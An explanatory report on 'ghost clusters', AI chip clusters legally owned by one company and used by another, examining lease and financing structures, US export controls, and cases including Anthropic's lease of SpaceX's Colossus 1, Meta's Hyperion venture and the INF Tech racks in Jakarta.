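# Ghost clusters: GPU clusters owned by one party and operated for another

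## What it means for a cluster to be owned by one party and run for another

In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips owned by a cloud provider in Japan, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). A cloud provider rents out computers over a network. The provider keeps the chips, and Tencent sends work to the chips from elsewhere.

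A ghost cluster is a large installation of AI chips that one party legally owns, while another decides what it is for and takes most of its output. The legal owner is the company that holds title to the chips. The strategic user is the party whose projects fill the cluster and whose needs determined its size, timing or design. In the example, Tencent is the strategic user and the Japanese provider is an intermediary, a company that stands between the chip seller and the strategic user as owner, operator, reseller or landlord. "Ghost cluster" is a descriptive label with no legal definition, and an arrangement that fits it may be both legal and public.

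The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through a few in sequence. Each server holds several GPUs, and each rack, a cabinet with its own power and network connections, holds several servers. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs. A GPU cluster is a set of racks on a network fast enough for thousands of chips to share one job, such as training a language model. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that most clusters then being built by "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out little except GPUs) had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. Tencent's deal covers about seven times that number.

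### Who holds which part

Different companies may own different parts of a cluster. Some data centre companies own a building, with its power supply and cooling, and lease space to tenants who bring their own machines. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Financing the Data Center Boom*, puts the physical and electrical plant at 30% to 50% of a data centre's capital cost. The chips may belong to the company that rents them out, or to a specialist financier that buys GPUs and leases them to an operator. *GPUaaS*, a guide to the rental market by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the second arrangement to the operator's reluctance to own hardware that goes out of date so fast. The supply chain may also include a server maker that resells the chips inside finished machines, and an importer that obtains the permits.

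Many lenders look mainly at the owner's customer when they finance a cluster. Clifford Chance's *Data centres and AI compute infrastructure insights 2026* (2026) describes GPU loans that lenders size to the revenue a customer has promised, rather than to the cloud company's balance sheet or the resale value of the chips. This is how a company with modest assets can own a very expensive cluster. It also means the lender has studied the customer's credit, and so has a good idea of whom the cluster is for.

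The customer makes its promise in a capacity contract, which reserves computing power for a period, often several years, without transferring ownership. The customer's control over the machines varies. At one end, the provider runs everything and the customer just uses a program. At the other, called "bare metal" service, the provider hands whole servers to a single customer, who installs its own software and decides what runs. Even then, the operator normally keeps some access. Patel and Nishball describe a separate management network that lets staff reinstall a server's operating system and monitor its temperature, fan speed and power draw. An operator with that access can tell that a cluster is busy, and can wipe it, without knowing what it is computing.

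The table gives the usual pattern for three kinds of cluster. Individual deals depart from it.

| Role | Self-owned cluster | Ordinary cloud | Single-customer cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title to the chips | The user | The cloud provider | The provider or a leasing company |
| Ownership of the building | The user or a landlord | The provider or a landlord | The provider or a landlord |
| Financing | The user's funds or loans | The provider's funds or loans | Loans that rest on the customer's contract |
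| Operation | The user | The provider | The provider, sometimes with the customer |
| Capacity contract | None needed | Many customers, small shares | One customer, most or all of the capacity |
| Administrator access | The user | The provider; customers within their own share | The customer on the servers; the provider on the management network |
| Choice of workload | The user | Each customer for its own share | The one customer |

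### When a rental becomes a ghost cluster

Accountants have long had to decide when a customer controls an asset that another company owns. Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* explains that, under the American lease standard, the customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset and the right to direct its use. In one of its examples, a utility agrees to buy all the electricity from a gas-fired plant for five years. It pays $300,000 a month to reserve the plant, plus $25 for each unit of electricity. The utility gets all the output but may not control the plant, because it may have no say in when or how much the plant produces. However, a customer that played a large part in designing an asset may have power over it even if the supplier operates it.

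A company that rents GPUs meets half of this test because it chooses its own jobs, but so does a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon. Tencent differs from the student in how much the cluster as a whole depends on the customer, which four facts help determine.

The share of capacity that the customer has reserved matters most, because the definition requires that one party take most of the output. A cluster with forty tenants has no strategic user, however large the tenants are. The length of the contract also matters, relative to the working life of the chips. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power planned for Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. GPUs age quickly, so rental contracts for them can be shorter than traditional cloud agreements, according to A&O Shearman. By the end of a seven-year contract, the owner may struggle to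 rent the chips to anyone else.

A customer's choice of hardware is only weak evidence that a cluster is run for that customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that a customer's order generally specifies the type of cluster and how the GPUs connect, so every large customer chooses hardware in some sense. The evidence is stronger if the owner bought the chips to the customer's design and only after the customer had signed.

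The last fact is who bears the loss if the customer leaves. In an ordinary rental the owner does, because it must find new tenants at the market price. A "take-or-pay" contract moves that loss to the customer, who owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. So does a residual value guarantee, in which the customer promises to make up the difference if the asset is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. But a partner at Clifford Chance warns in the firm's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) that credits for poor service can reduce what looks like a firm commitment to pay. Some chip manufacturers also guarantee part of the rental payments. In that case the manufacturer bears loss when the customer leaves, and this part of the test is weak evidence about the customer.

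Whether a cluster counts as a ghost cluster is a matter of degree. Suppose a cluster has 2,048 GPUs. A start-up that rents 256 of them for a month is an ordinary cloud customer. A company that reserves all 2,048 for five years, before the owner has ordered them, and must pay even if it withdraws, is the strategic user of a ghost cluster. If a company takes 60% of a standard cluster for two years and the owner could easily rent that share to others, the cluster could be classified either way. Patel and Nishball mention venture capital firms that set up clusters for the companies they invest in. Such a cluster falls outside the definition because the owner decided what it was for, even though others use it.

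### Why regulators look past the owner

Export control is the most common reason in the documented cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, has restricted advanced AI chips since October 2022 and revised those controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls are meant to limit the computing power available to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations list as Country Group D:5. They are less effective than intended if Chinese companies can rent chips that they are not allowed to buy.

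For most of the period since 2022, the rules governed transfers of the chips themselves. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Whether a sale needed a licence depended on how the regulations classified the chip, where it was going and who would receive it. Sales to some recipients, including companies on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign parties, needed a licence wherever the recipient was. The American exporter or the foreign reexporter applied for the licence, and BIS considered, among other things, whether the chips might end up in China, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*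 (2025).

The classification depends partly on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of about 16,000. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, according to the licence instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces, so a thousand such chips have a TPP of about 16 million.

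Under a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), from January 2026 BIS would review applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, from the United States to China case by case if the seller met certain conditions. It would presume denial if the same chips were going to China from a third country, or to a buyer outside China with a Chinese parent company. A Chinese company that wanted to own such chips in Japan would therefore probably be refused. If it instead rented them from a Japanese company that owned them and kept them in Japan, the rental was generally not an export. This difference explains much of the demand for intermediaries.

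Some AI rules apply only to developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. To enforce such a rule, an official needs to know who ran the training and how large it was, and knowing who owns the cluster doesn't establish either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for reporting by cloud providers on these grounds. Most AI development happens on rented chips, so a list of chip owners and locations gives only limited information about how the chips are used. Tan notes that a developer can also split one training run across several clusters, in which case no single owner sees the total.

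It can also be hard to establish who is responsible when a rented cluster is misused. If someone uses one to build a tool for cyberattacks, investigators will start with the owner, who may know only the company that pays the bill. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers should keep records that connect customers and their usage to real people and organisations. They think providers could probably use data they largely already have to distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model, and to measure the computing power involved. Finer details, such as the training data, would require access to the customer's code and files.

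### Rental, concealment and diversion

News coverage of Chinese access to American chips often runs together three things that differ in law and in the evidence they call for.

Lawful remote use is the simplest arrangement. A company rents chips that someone else imported legally, and nobody hides who the customer is. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use 36,000 B200 GPUs in Malaysia, and that Nvidia called the arrangement perfectly legal. Tan, who, unlike Nvidia, had no chips to sell, reached the same view of such rentals in May 2026 and extended it to data centres inside the United States. A&O Shearman was slightly more cautious, saying that American controls generally did not restrict cloud rental, but that BIS guidance suggested renting chips to certain users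 for AI training could require a licence. Since November 2026 BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, so any judgement about a deal has to take its date into account.

Concealed ownership or control means that someone hides who owns or controls a company. Every company has one or more beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control it, whatever names appear on its register. A company in a group also has an ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (SemiAnalysis) gives the example of Volvo. Most of its customers think of it as Swedish, but the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it, so a rule based on the ultimate parent treats it as Chinese. Geely's ownership is public, but other companies hide such links behind nominees or shell companies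 (firms with little business of their own), and their motive may have nothing to do with chips. Quartz (2026) reported on shell companies and secrecy agreements in land deals for American data centres, where local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in less than a year.

Diversion is the movement of chips to a place or user other than the authorised one. A trader who declares a shipment for Malaysia and then sends it on to Shanghai without the required licence is smuggling, even if the trader's ownership is on public record. Evidence of diversion is physical, such as serial numbers, customs papers, or empty racks where an inspector expected full ones. A capacity contract with a Chinese customer does not prove that chips were diverted.

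The categories can overlap. Suppose a company conceals its Chinese parent to buy chips for a data centre in Japan, where a buyer without such a parent would need no licence. The sale needs a licence because of the parent, but the seller does not know this and never applies for one. The chips go to the declared address and stay there, so an inspector who counts them will find them all and still not detect the violation, which depends on who owns the company.

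## Openly disclosed leases between American companies

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a competitor's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI built the site for its own Grok models, and his rocket company SpaceX took it over when it acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, in a statement that appears in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates the site's power at 340 megawatts and its cost at $12.9 billion, and considers Anthropic's figures roughly consistent with its own.

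Neither company hid the deal, and each had a commercial reason for it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of latency (delays as data travels between sites) and mismatched chips. Such problems matter most when a company trains one model across several sites, and less when it answers users' questions, because separate groups of chips can handle separate requests. SpaceX said that Anthropic would use the capacity for its Claude subscribers. The rent also helped SpaceX's accounts. Its AI segment had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, and Anthropic's full fee at that point was $3.75 billion a quarter.

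Anthropic expected to have the 300 megawatts within the month, while some of its other new suppliers would not deliver until 2027. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the company-filings newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, mentions two of these suppliers. AMD, a rival of Nvidia, is due to supply a first gigawatt of capacity in the first half of 2027, and the data centre company TeraWulf is due to deliver about 401 megawatts from late 2027.

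### Who controls the Memphis chips

Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that SpaceX owns the GPUs. SpaceX probably runs the site too, because its prospectus calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and under an ordinary cloud contract the provider operates the machines.

Anthropic decides what the chips do. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to divide its work among different kinds of chips at different suppliers. SpaceX did not file the contracts themselves with its prospectus, so outsiders cannot check who holds administrator access to the servers or how much SpaceX can observe. Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply it with computing power, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. SpaceX could presumably gain similar insight.

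Either side can end the lease at fairly short notice, although the terms have tightened. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's June disclosures with those Anthropic made in October, when Anthropic filed to go public.

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
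| Total over the full term | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Initial period without a right to cancel | Three months | Until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Notice after that | 90 days, by either side | 90 days, by either side |

The $120.5 billion is a maximum, which the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Musk played down the deal's length from the start, calling it a 180-day lease in May and writing that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". Anthropic therefore decides what the chips run during the lease, but SpaceX can reclaim them for its own models.

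SpaceX also carries most of the risk. Under the June terms, Anthropic could have left after about six months, having paid at most $7.5 billion, well below the estimated cost of Colossus 1. That fee also covered chips at a second site, Colossus II. SpaceX would then have had to find another use for the machines to recover its investment. It told the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that this would be easy because computing power was so scarce.

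Colossus 1 fits the definition of a ghost cluster while the lease runs, because SpaceX owns it and Anthropic gets all of its output. But Anthropic is a weak example of a strategic user, since xAI chose the hardware before Anthropic was a customer and Anthropic can end the lease.

SpaceX's contract with Google is a better example of a customer influencing when an owner installed chips. Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, with the full fee starting in October. If SpaceX missed a delivery deadline of 30 September, Google could, after a month's grace, cancel or take fewer chips. Cape Fear Advisors reasonably inferred from the payment schedule that SpaceX had not yet installed the chips when it signed, since a seller with 110,000 GPUs already running would have charged the full price at once.

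### How a special-purpose company works

SpaceX also has rockets, satellites and its own AI models to run, but in other deals the legal owner is a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one asset and collect rent on it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, used this structure in October 2025 to pay for Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana.

1. Investors set up the company. Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%, according to a blogger, findvalue23, in *Study*.
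2. The user signs a lease before there is anything to use. Meta announced that it had leased all the facilities of the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. findvalue23 gives the full sequence as five periods of four years, starting in June 2029.
3. The company borrows on the strength of the lease. The bond came to $27.3 billion, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), and the investment manager PIMCO was among the buyers.
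4. The company builds the asset and keeps title to it. A subsidiary called Laidley will own the finished campus. By findvalue23's account, Meta covers any costs beyond 105% of the budget, and must pay full rent even if construction runs late, in return for credits that it gets back gradually.
5. The company uses the rent to repay its lenders.

Meta could leave after four years, which is the main risk for lenders. Large technology companies usually lease data centres for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Meta wanted the option to leave because it was unsure how much computing power it would need in the long run. To offset the risk, it gave the venture a capped residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation.

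The short lease also reduces the debt Meta reports. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a liability for rent when the lease begins, and only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay, so a four-year lease adds much less than a twenty-year one. New Constructs' *Closing A New Accounting Loophole Residual Value Guarantees* (2026) explains that the guarantee adds nothing unless Meta thinks it will probably have to pay. Meta also concluded that it does not control the venture in the accounting sense, so it leaves the venture's debts, including the bond, off its balance sheet.

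IFR's columnist thought that conclusion fitted badly with bond investors' belief that they were taking a risk on Meta. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for the judgements that auditors find hardest.

Hyperion is a better example of the financing than of a ghost cluster. The venture owns the buildings, power supply and cooling. If Meta installs its own chips there, it will be both their legal owner and their user.

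Investors have used the same structure for chips. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a company that bought AI chips designed by Google and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the company's roughly $35 billion of debt, so the lenders can claim most of their money from Broadcom if Anthropic fails to pay. Of the four companies involved, the owner of the chips has the least effect on how the cluster is used.

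A lender to such a company can usually seize the chips if the borrower defaults, but it is most likely to need them when demand has fallen and other owners are selling too. The lease is better security, as long as the customer cannot easily get out of it.

### How take-or-pay moves the risk

A take-or-pay contract gives lenders that assurance, since the customer must pay even for idle capacity. Suppose a company buys a cluster for $100 million, $80 million of it borrowed. Running the cluster costs $10 million a year, busy or idle. One customer reserves the whole cluster for four years at $40 million a year. After the first year the customer needs only a quarter of the capacity, and the owner can't find anyone to take the rest. The table leaves out interest and the chips' resale value at the end.

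| Contract | Customer pays over four years | Left after running costs | Owner's result after buying the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only for capacity used | $70 million | $30 million | Loss of $70 million |
| Customer gives 90 days' notice after the first year | $50 million | $10 million | Loss of $90 million |
| Take-or-pay | $160 million | $120 million | Gain of $20 million |

The customer's needs are the same in the first and third rows, but under take-or-pay it pays the owner $90 million more. If the customer pays only for use, the owner has $30 million to put toward the $80 million it owes its lender. Under take-or-pay, the owner can repay the whole loan and have $40 million left for interest and its own investors.

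A residual value guarantee would move still more of the risk to the customer. If the customer had guaranteed that the chips would be worth $20 million after four years, and they sold for $5 million, the customer would owe the owner the $15 million difference. The owner's main remaining risk would be that the customer couldn't pay. But the owner holds title to the chips throughout all three contracts, so a register of chip owners would contain the same entry for each.

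Anthropic has signed both kinds of contract. In September 2026 it expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of this spending or had to pay it regardless of use. The draft included at least $111.1 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote, and the Amazon contract has similar terms. If Anthropic's business shrinks, it could leave Memphis long before it could stop paying Google and Amazon for chips it no longer uses.

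### What these cases mean for regulators

Anthropic rented GPUs in Tennessee because SpaceX had a working data centre there to spare. No export rule stopped Anthropic from buying its own. Meta split the ownership of Hyperion from its use for accounting reasons and flexibility. A regulator who treated every such split as a sign of evasion would have to investigate much of the American AI industry, including most of Anthropic's suppliers.

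Unfamiliar company names are also weak warning signs. Meta announced the Hyperion venture and described the guarantee in its annual report, but an official who looked up Hyperion's owner would find Laidley, a name that gives no hint of Meta, and might take it for a front company. New Constructs, which accuses Meta of hiding billions in potential liabilities, bases its account of the guarantee on that annual report.

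Much of what is public about SpaceX's lease to Anthropic was disclosed only because both companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's first announcement omitted the price and exit terms, which SpaceX disclosed two weeks later because it had to file a prospectus. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since its final prospectus in June. SpaceX reported that 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue came from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

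A privately held cloud company in Malaysia or Japan may not have to disclose even that much. If it does not publicise a large contract with ByteDance or Tencent, it may simply be keeping ordinary commercial terms private. A regulator who wants to know who uses its chips will generally have to ask the company.

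## INF Tech and the Nvidia racks in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced the chips in a Jakarta cluster from the manufacturer to their user, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in California, which sold them in finished racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. Indosat then rented them to INF Tech.

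### Nvidia's sale to Aivres

Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia and took title to them. Both were American companies doing business in the United States, and Tan notes that a sale between two such companies is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. Nvidia therefore needed no licence. It could not lawfully sell chips that it knew someone would export illegally, but it did not have to ask who would eventually use them.

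Nvidia told the Journal that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. That check would have applied to Aivres, and perhaps to Indosat, which worked directly with Nvidia on AI services for Indonesian speakers, according to Gomes in *Indonesia Tech Leaders Team With NVIDIA and Partners to Launch Nation's AI*. Whether Nvidia knew about INF is not public, but it could probably have found out by asking Aivres.

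### Aivres's sale to Indosat

Indosat bought 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks for about $100 million. Aivres negotiated the sale in mid-2024, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025). Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. The price was about $3.1 million a rack, or $43,000 for each chip and its share of the other equipment. Indosat still owns the racks.

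Aivres knew who the user would be because it had found INF for Indosat. Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after INF had signed a contract for the capacity. This is the best evidence that INF was a strategic user. The choice of hardware is weak evidence, since GB200 racks are a standard product that many other customers wanted.

Export law applied to this sale because American chips were going to a foreign owner. Aivres had to check whether the destination required a licence, whether any party was on the Entity List, and whether it knew of a prohibited use. The rules at the time did not generally require a licence to send such chips to an Indonesian company, and neither Indosat nor INF was on the list. A sale to INF itself would have required a licence, even for delivery to Jakarta, because INF is headquartered in China.

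### Indosat's contract with INF

INF received computing power but no hardware. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan representatives took part in the negotiations, according to the Journal's sources, but INF signed the contract. Fudan was not on the Entity List either.

The racks had reached Jakarta by October 2025. INF planned to use them to train models for financial work and for scientific research such as drug discovery. Indosat knew its customer's name and nationality. Its chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Journal that American and Chinese customers went through the same process. "If it clears all the regulations, we support it," he said. Like other foreign cloud providers at the time, Indosat generally needed no licence to rent out its chips.

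Neither the rent nor the length of the contract is public, so it is hard to tell whether INF or Indosat would bear the loss if INF left early. Sinha also said that the installation would support AI tools for Indonesia and Southeast Asia. He may have meant INF's own products, or that other customers would get some of the capacity. If INF has all 2,304 chips for several years, this is a clear case of a ghost cluster.

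Some accounts of the Journal's article wrongly placed the racks in China, which made a lawful rental look like smuggling. PC Gamer wrote that they had been delivered "to Chinese shores", and Asia Times described servers "diverted into China". Tom's Hardware and Fudzilla placed them in Jakarta, and Sinha said that INF never gets physical access to the chips.

### Why lawyers judged it lawful

Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal as long as INF did not work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That condition reflects an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on how an item will be used. Such a control can apply even when the destination is unrestricted and no party is on the Entity List.

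INF said that it does no research with military applications and complies with American export controls. Its suppliers would struggle to check this. Indosat would need INF's code and data to distinguish a model for drug discovery from one for military intelligence, and Aivres no longer has the machines. The legality of the deal therefore depends partly on how INF uses the machines, which only INF is well placed to know.

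Critics reply that INF's present intentions offer little reassurance, because the Chinese government can compel a civilian company to help the armed forces. This is a reasonable argument for a stricter rule, but it does not make the 2024 sale illegal. The rule in force at the time applied to military uses the exporter knew about, and a general possibility that the government might later pressure INF does not amount to such knowledge.

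Tan considers the cluster's 2,300 Blackwell chips enough to fine-tune (adjust) an existing frontier model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tan probably overstates the shortfall. Each chip can perform about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. If training used 40% of that capacity, the cluster would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, close to public estimates for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A company would need more chips to compete with the largest developers, but it could train a substantial model in Jakarta.

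### Who owns Aivres

Both Aivres and Indosat knew of INF's role, but it is still unclear who owns Aivres. Aivres grew out of the American business of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. The Commerce Department put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 after finding that it had acquired American goods "in support of China's military modernization efforts", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Blacklists Chinese Tech Firms Loongson and Inspur*. Inspur then renamed its California operation Aivres, which kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which recounts a New York Times investigation.

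According to Asia Times, Inspur's Shenzhen-listed arm reported Aivres Systems as its wholly owned American distributor in August 2023, but its next annual report, published in April 2024, did not mention Aivres. In November 2025 the Journal reported that Inspur owned a third of Aivres's parent company. Some Chinese commentators have claimed that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology now controls Aivres, but they cite no official announcement.

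These reports could all be accurate for different dates. They do not show whether Inspur still controls Aivres, because a shareholder with a third of the votes can control a company if the other shareholders are its allies or are too scattered to oppose it. Aivres does not disclose its owners. Anyone who checked in mid-2024, when Aivres was negotiating with Indosat, could have found Inspur's August 2023 report and asked what had changed.

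The restrictions on Inspur did not extend to Aivres for two reasons. First, the Entity List restricted the companies named on it, and BIS had not named Aivres. When BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, five were in China and one was in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Second, a listing mainly restricts exports to the listed company, and Aivres could buy its chips inside the United States.

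However, American law bars companies anywhere from buying restricted technology on behalf of a blacklisted company, as Eastern Mirror notes. Aivres's chip purchases may therefore be lawful if they are for its own business, even though Inspur shares in the profits, but illegal if they are for Inspur. The invoices could look identical in either case. In the Jakarta deal, Indosat got the chips and INF got the computing power, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Inspur received either.

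### The investigations of 2026

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that federal officials had begun looking into Aivres's business, citing four officials who spoke anonymously. It was unclear how far the inquiry had got. The newspaper examined thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and calculated that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of high-end equipment to Southeast Asian buyers from April 2024 to February 2026, including over $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The Jakarta order would be less than 2% of the total. Other buyers included Megaspeed and Aolani, two companies that provide cloud services to Chinese customers from Malaysia, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

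The Times described two kinds of trade, which some summaries treated as one. Many of the servers went to data centres in Southeast Asia that rent computing power to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. This resembles the Jakarta arrangement, and the chips' location does not make it unlawful.

The other trade brought servers into China itself. *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), reports that a Chinese company called Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. Over 1,500 of them were priced like advanced AI equipment. Maginfra has no apparent direct link to Inspur, but it has a state-owned background and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents used to work for Inspur.

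If those servers contained restricted chips and nobody had a licence, shipping them to China was diversion. But prices are only indirect evidence of what was inside, and a nearby address and former employees are weak evidence that Inspur controls Maginfra. These facts are still good reasons for officials to inspect the servers and ask who paid for them. They do not change the legal position of the racks in Jakarta, which have no reported connection to Maginfra.

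Aivres did not reply to the Journal or the Times, and Inspur and Maginfra did not reply to the Times. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that the company does not support diversion and works with well-known partners to ensure that sales comply with export rules. Nvidia has continued to work with Aivres, which it named in May 2026 among more than 20 companies putting servers for its next generation of AI technology into full production.

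In November 2026, CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* that two of Nvidia's Californian customers were Chinese-owned. Kommersant identified them as Aivres and RiCloud AI, and noted that Aivres held Nvidia's highest partner status.

### Which rules would have required INF's name

Aivres had introduced INF to Indosat, and Indosat had a contract with INF. Either Aivres or Indosat could have told BIS in 2024 that INF was the user, but no American rule required them to. The Journal learned from people familiar with the negotiations how INF had entered the deal.

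The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, might have changed this by tightening controls on chip sales to countries such as Indonesia. But the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). Although Aivres had negotiated its sale before the rule existed, licence requirements generally apply when goods are shipped, so the rule could still have covered racks shipped later.

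Tom's Hardware wrote that the rule would have prevented the deal. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told the Journal only that it would have given the government a chance to scrutinise the customer as well as the exporter. Without it, she said, the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence". Kendler is now a partner at Mayer Brown, the law firm that published *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025). She was defending her own administration's policy, but her account is more plausible than Tom's Hardware's, because a licence application would have let BIS ask about INF, and BIS might then have approved the sale.

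Nvidia, by contrast, said the Biden controls had "crippled innovation" and helped foreign rivals. That criticism does not address whether officials should know who uses the chips.

Tan points out that BIS could already have restricted remote use by attaching conditions to export licences, but had not done so. For a sale like the one to Indosat, it would first have had to require a licence. The table compares several rules that concern different parties in the chain.

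| Rule or guidance | What it looks at | Effect on the Jakarta deal |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, as it applied in 2024 | Whether a party is named on the list | None of the parties was |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip sales to countries such as Indonesia | BIS could have reviewed the customer, but the government did not enforce the rule |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Whether a listed company owns at least 50% of a foreign company | Aivres is American, and Inspur's reported stake is one-third |
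| BIS guidance, May 2026 | Whether the buyer's ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | INF rented the chips and did not buy them |

INF wanted to expand with local data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to people familiar with its plans. If those operators order advanced chips now, the BIS rule of November 2026 may require a licence, depending on how much of the computing power is for INF and other Chinese customers.

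## ByteDance, Tencent and clusters built for a single customer

On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a small Southeast Asian provider, on a Malaysian cluster about sixteen times the size of the one in Jakarta. According to Reuters' summary, the new cluster would have 500 NVL72 racks with 36,000 B200 chips and would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani would own and operate the machines, which would come through Aivres, the server builder in the Jakarta deal. ByteDance wanted to use them for AI research outside China and to meet demand from its customers worldwide.

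Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and a cluster for one customer would cost 25 times as much.

### Who ordered and paid for the Malaysian cluster

The Journal described ByteDance as assembling the computing power and Aolani as its partner, which suggests that ByteDance started the project, but it is not public who approached whom. According to Tom's Hardware, Aolani had already been leasing servers with H100 chips, the generation before Blackwell, to ByteDance since February 2025. Tom's Hardware guessed that this smaller cluster was probably a trial to check that the machines suited ByteDance and that American regulators would not object. A trial would be a sensible step before an order of this size.

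It is also unclear who is paying. Someone has reportedly made the first payments, but Aolani could hardly have bought the whole cluster with its own money. A lender may have financed it on the strength of ByteDance's contract, Aolani may have found new investors, or ByteDance may have paid in advance, which would make it the cluster's financier as well as its user. The estimate works out to about $5 million a rack, compared with the $3.1 million that Indosat paid, so it may include networking and storage.

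The length of ByteDance's contract and the share of capacity it has reserved are not public. The reports describe all 500 racks as intended for ByteDance, but this is a plan, and the contract may not guarantee it.

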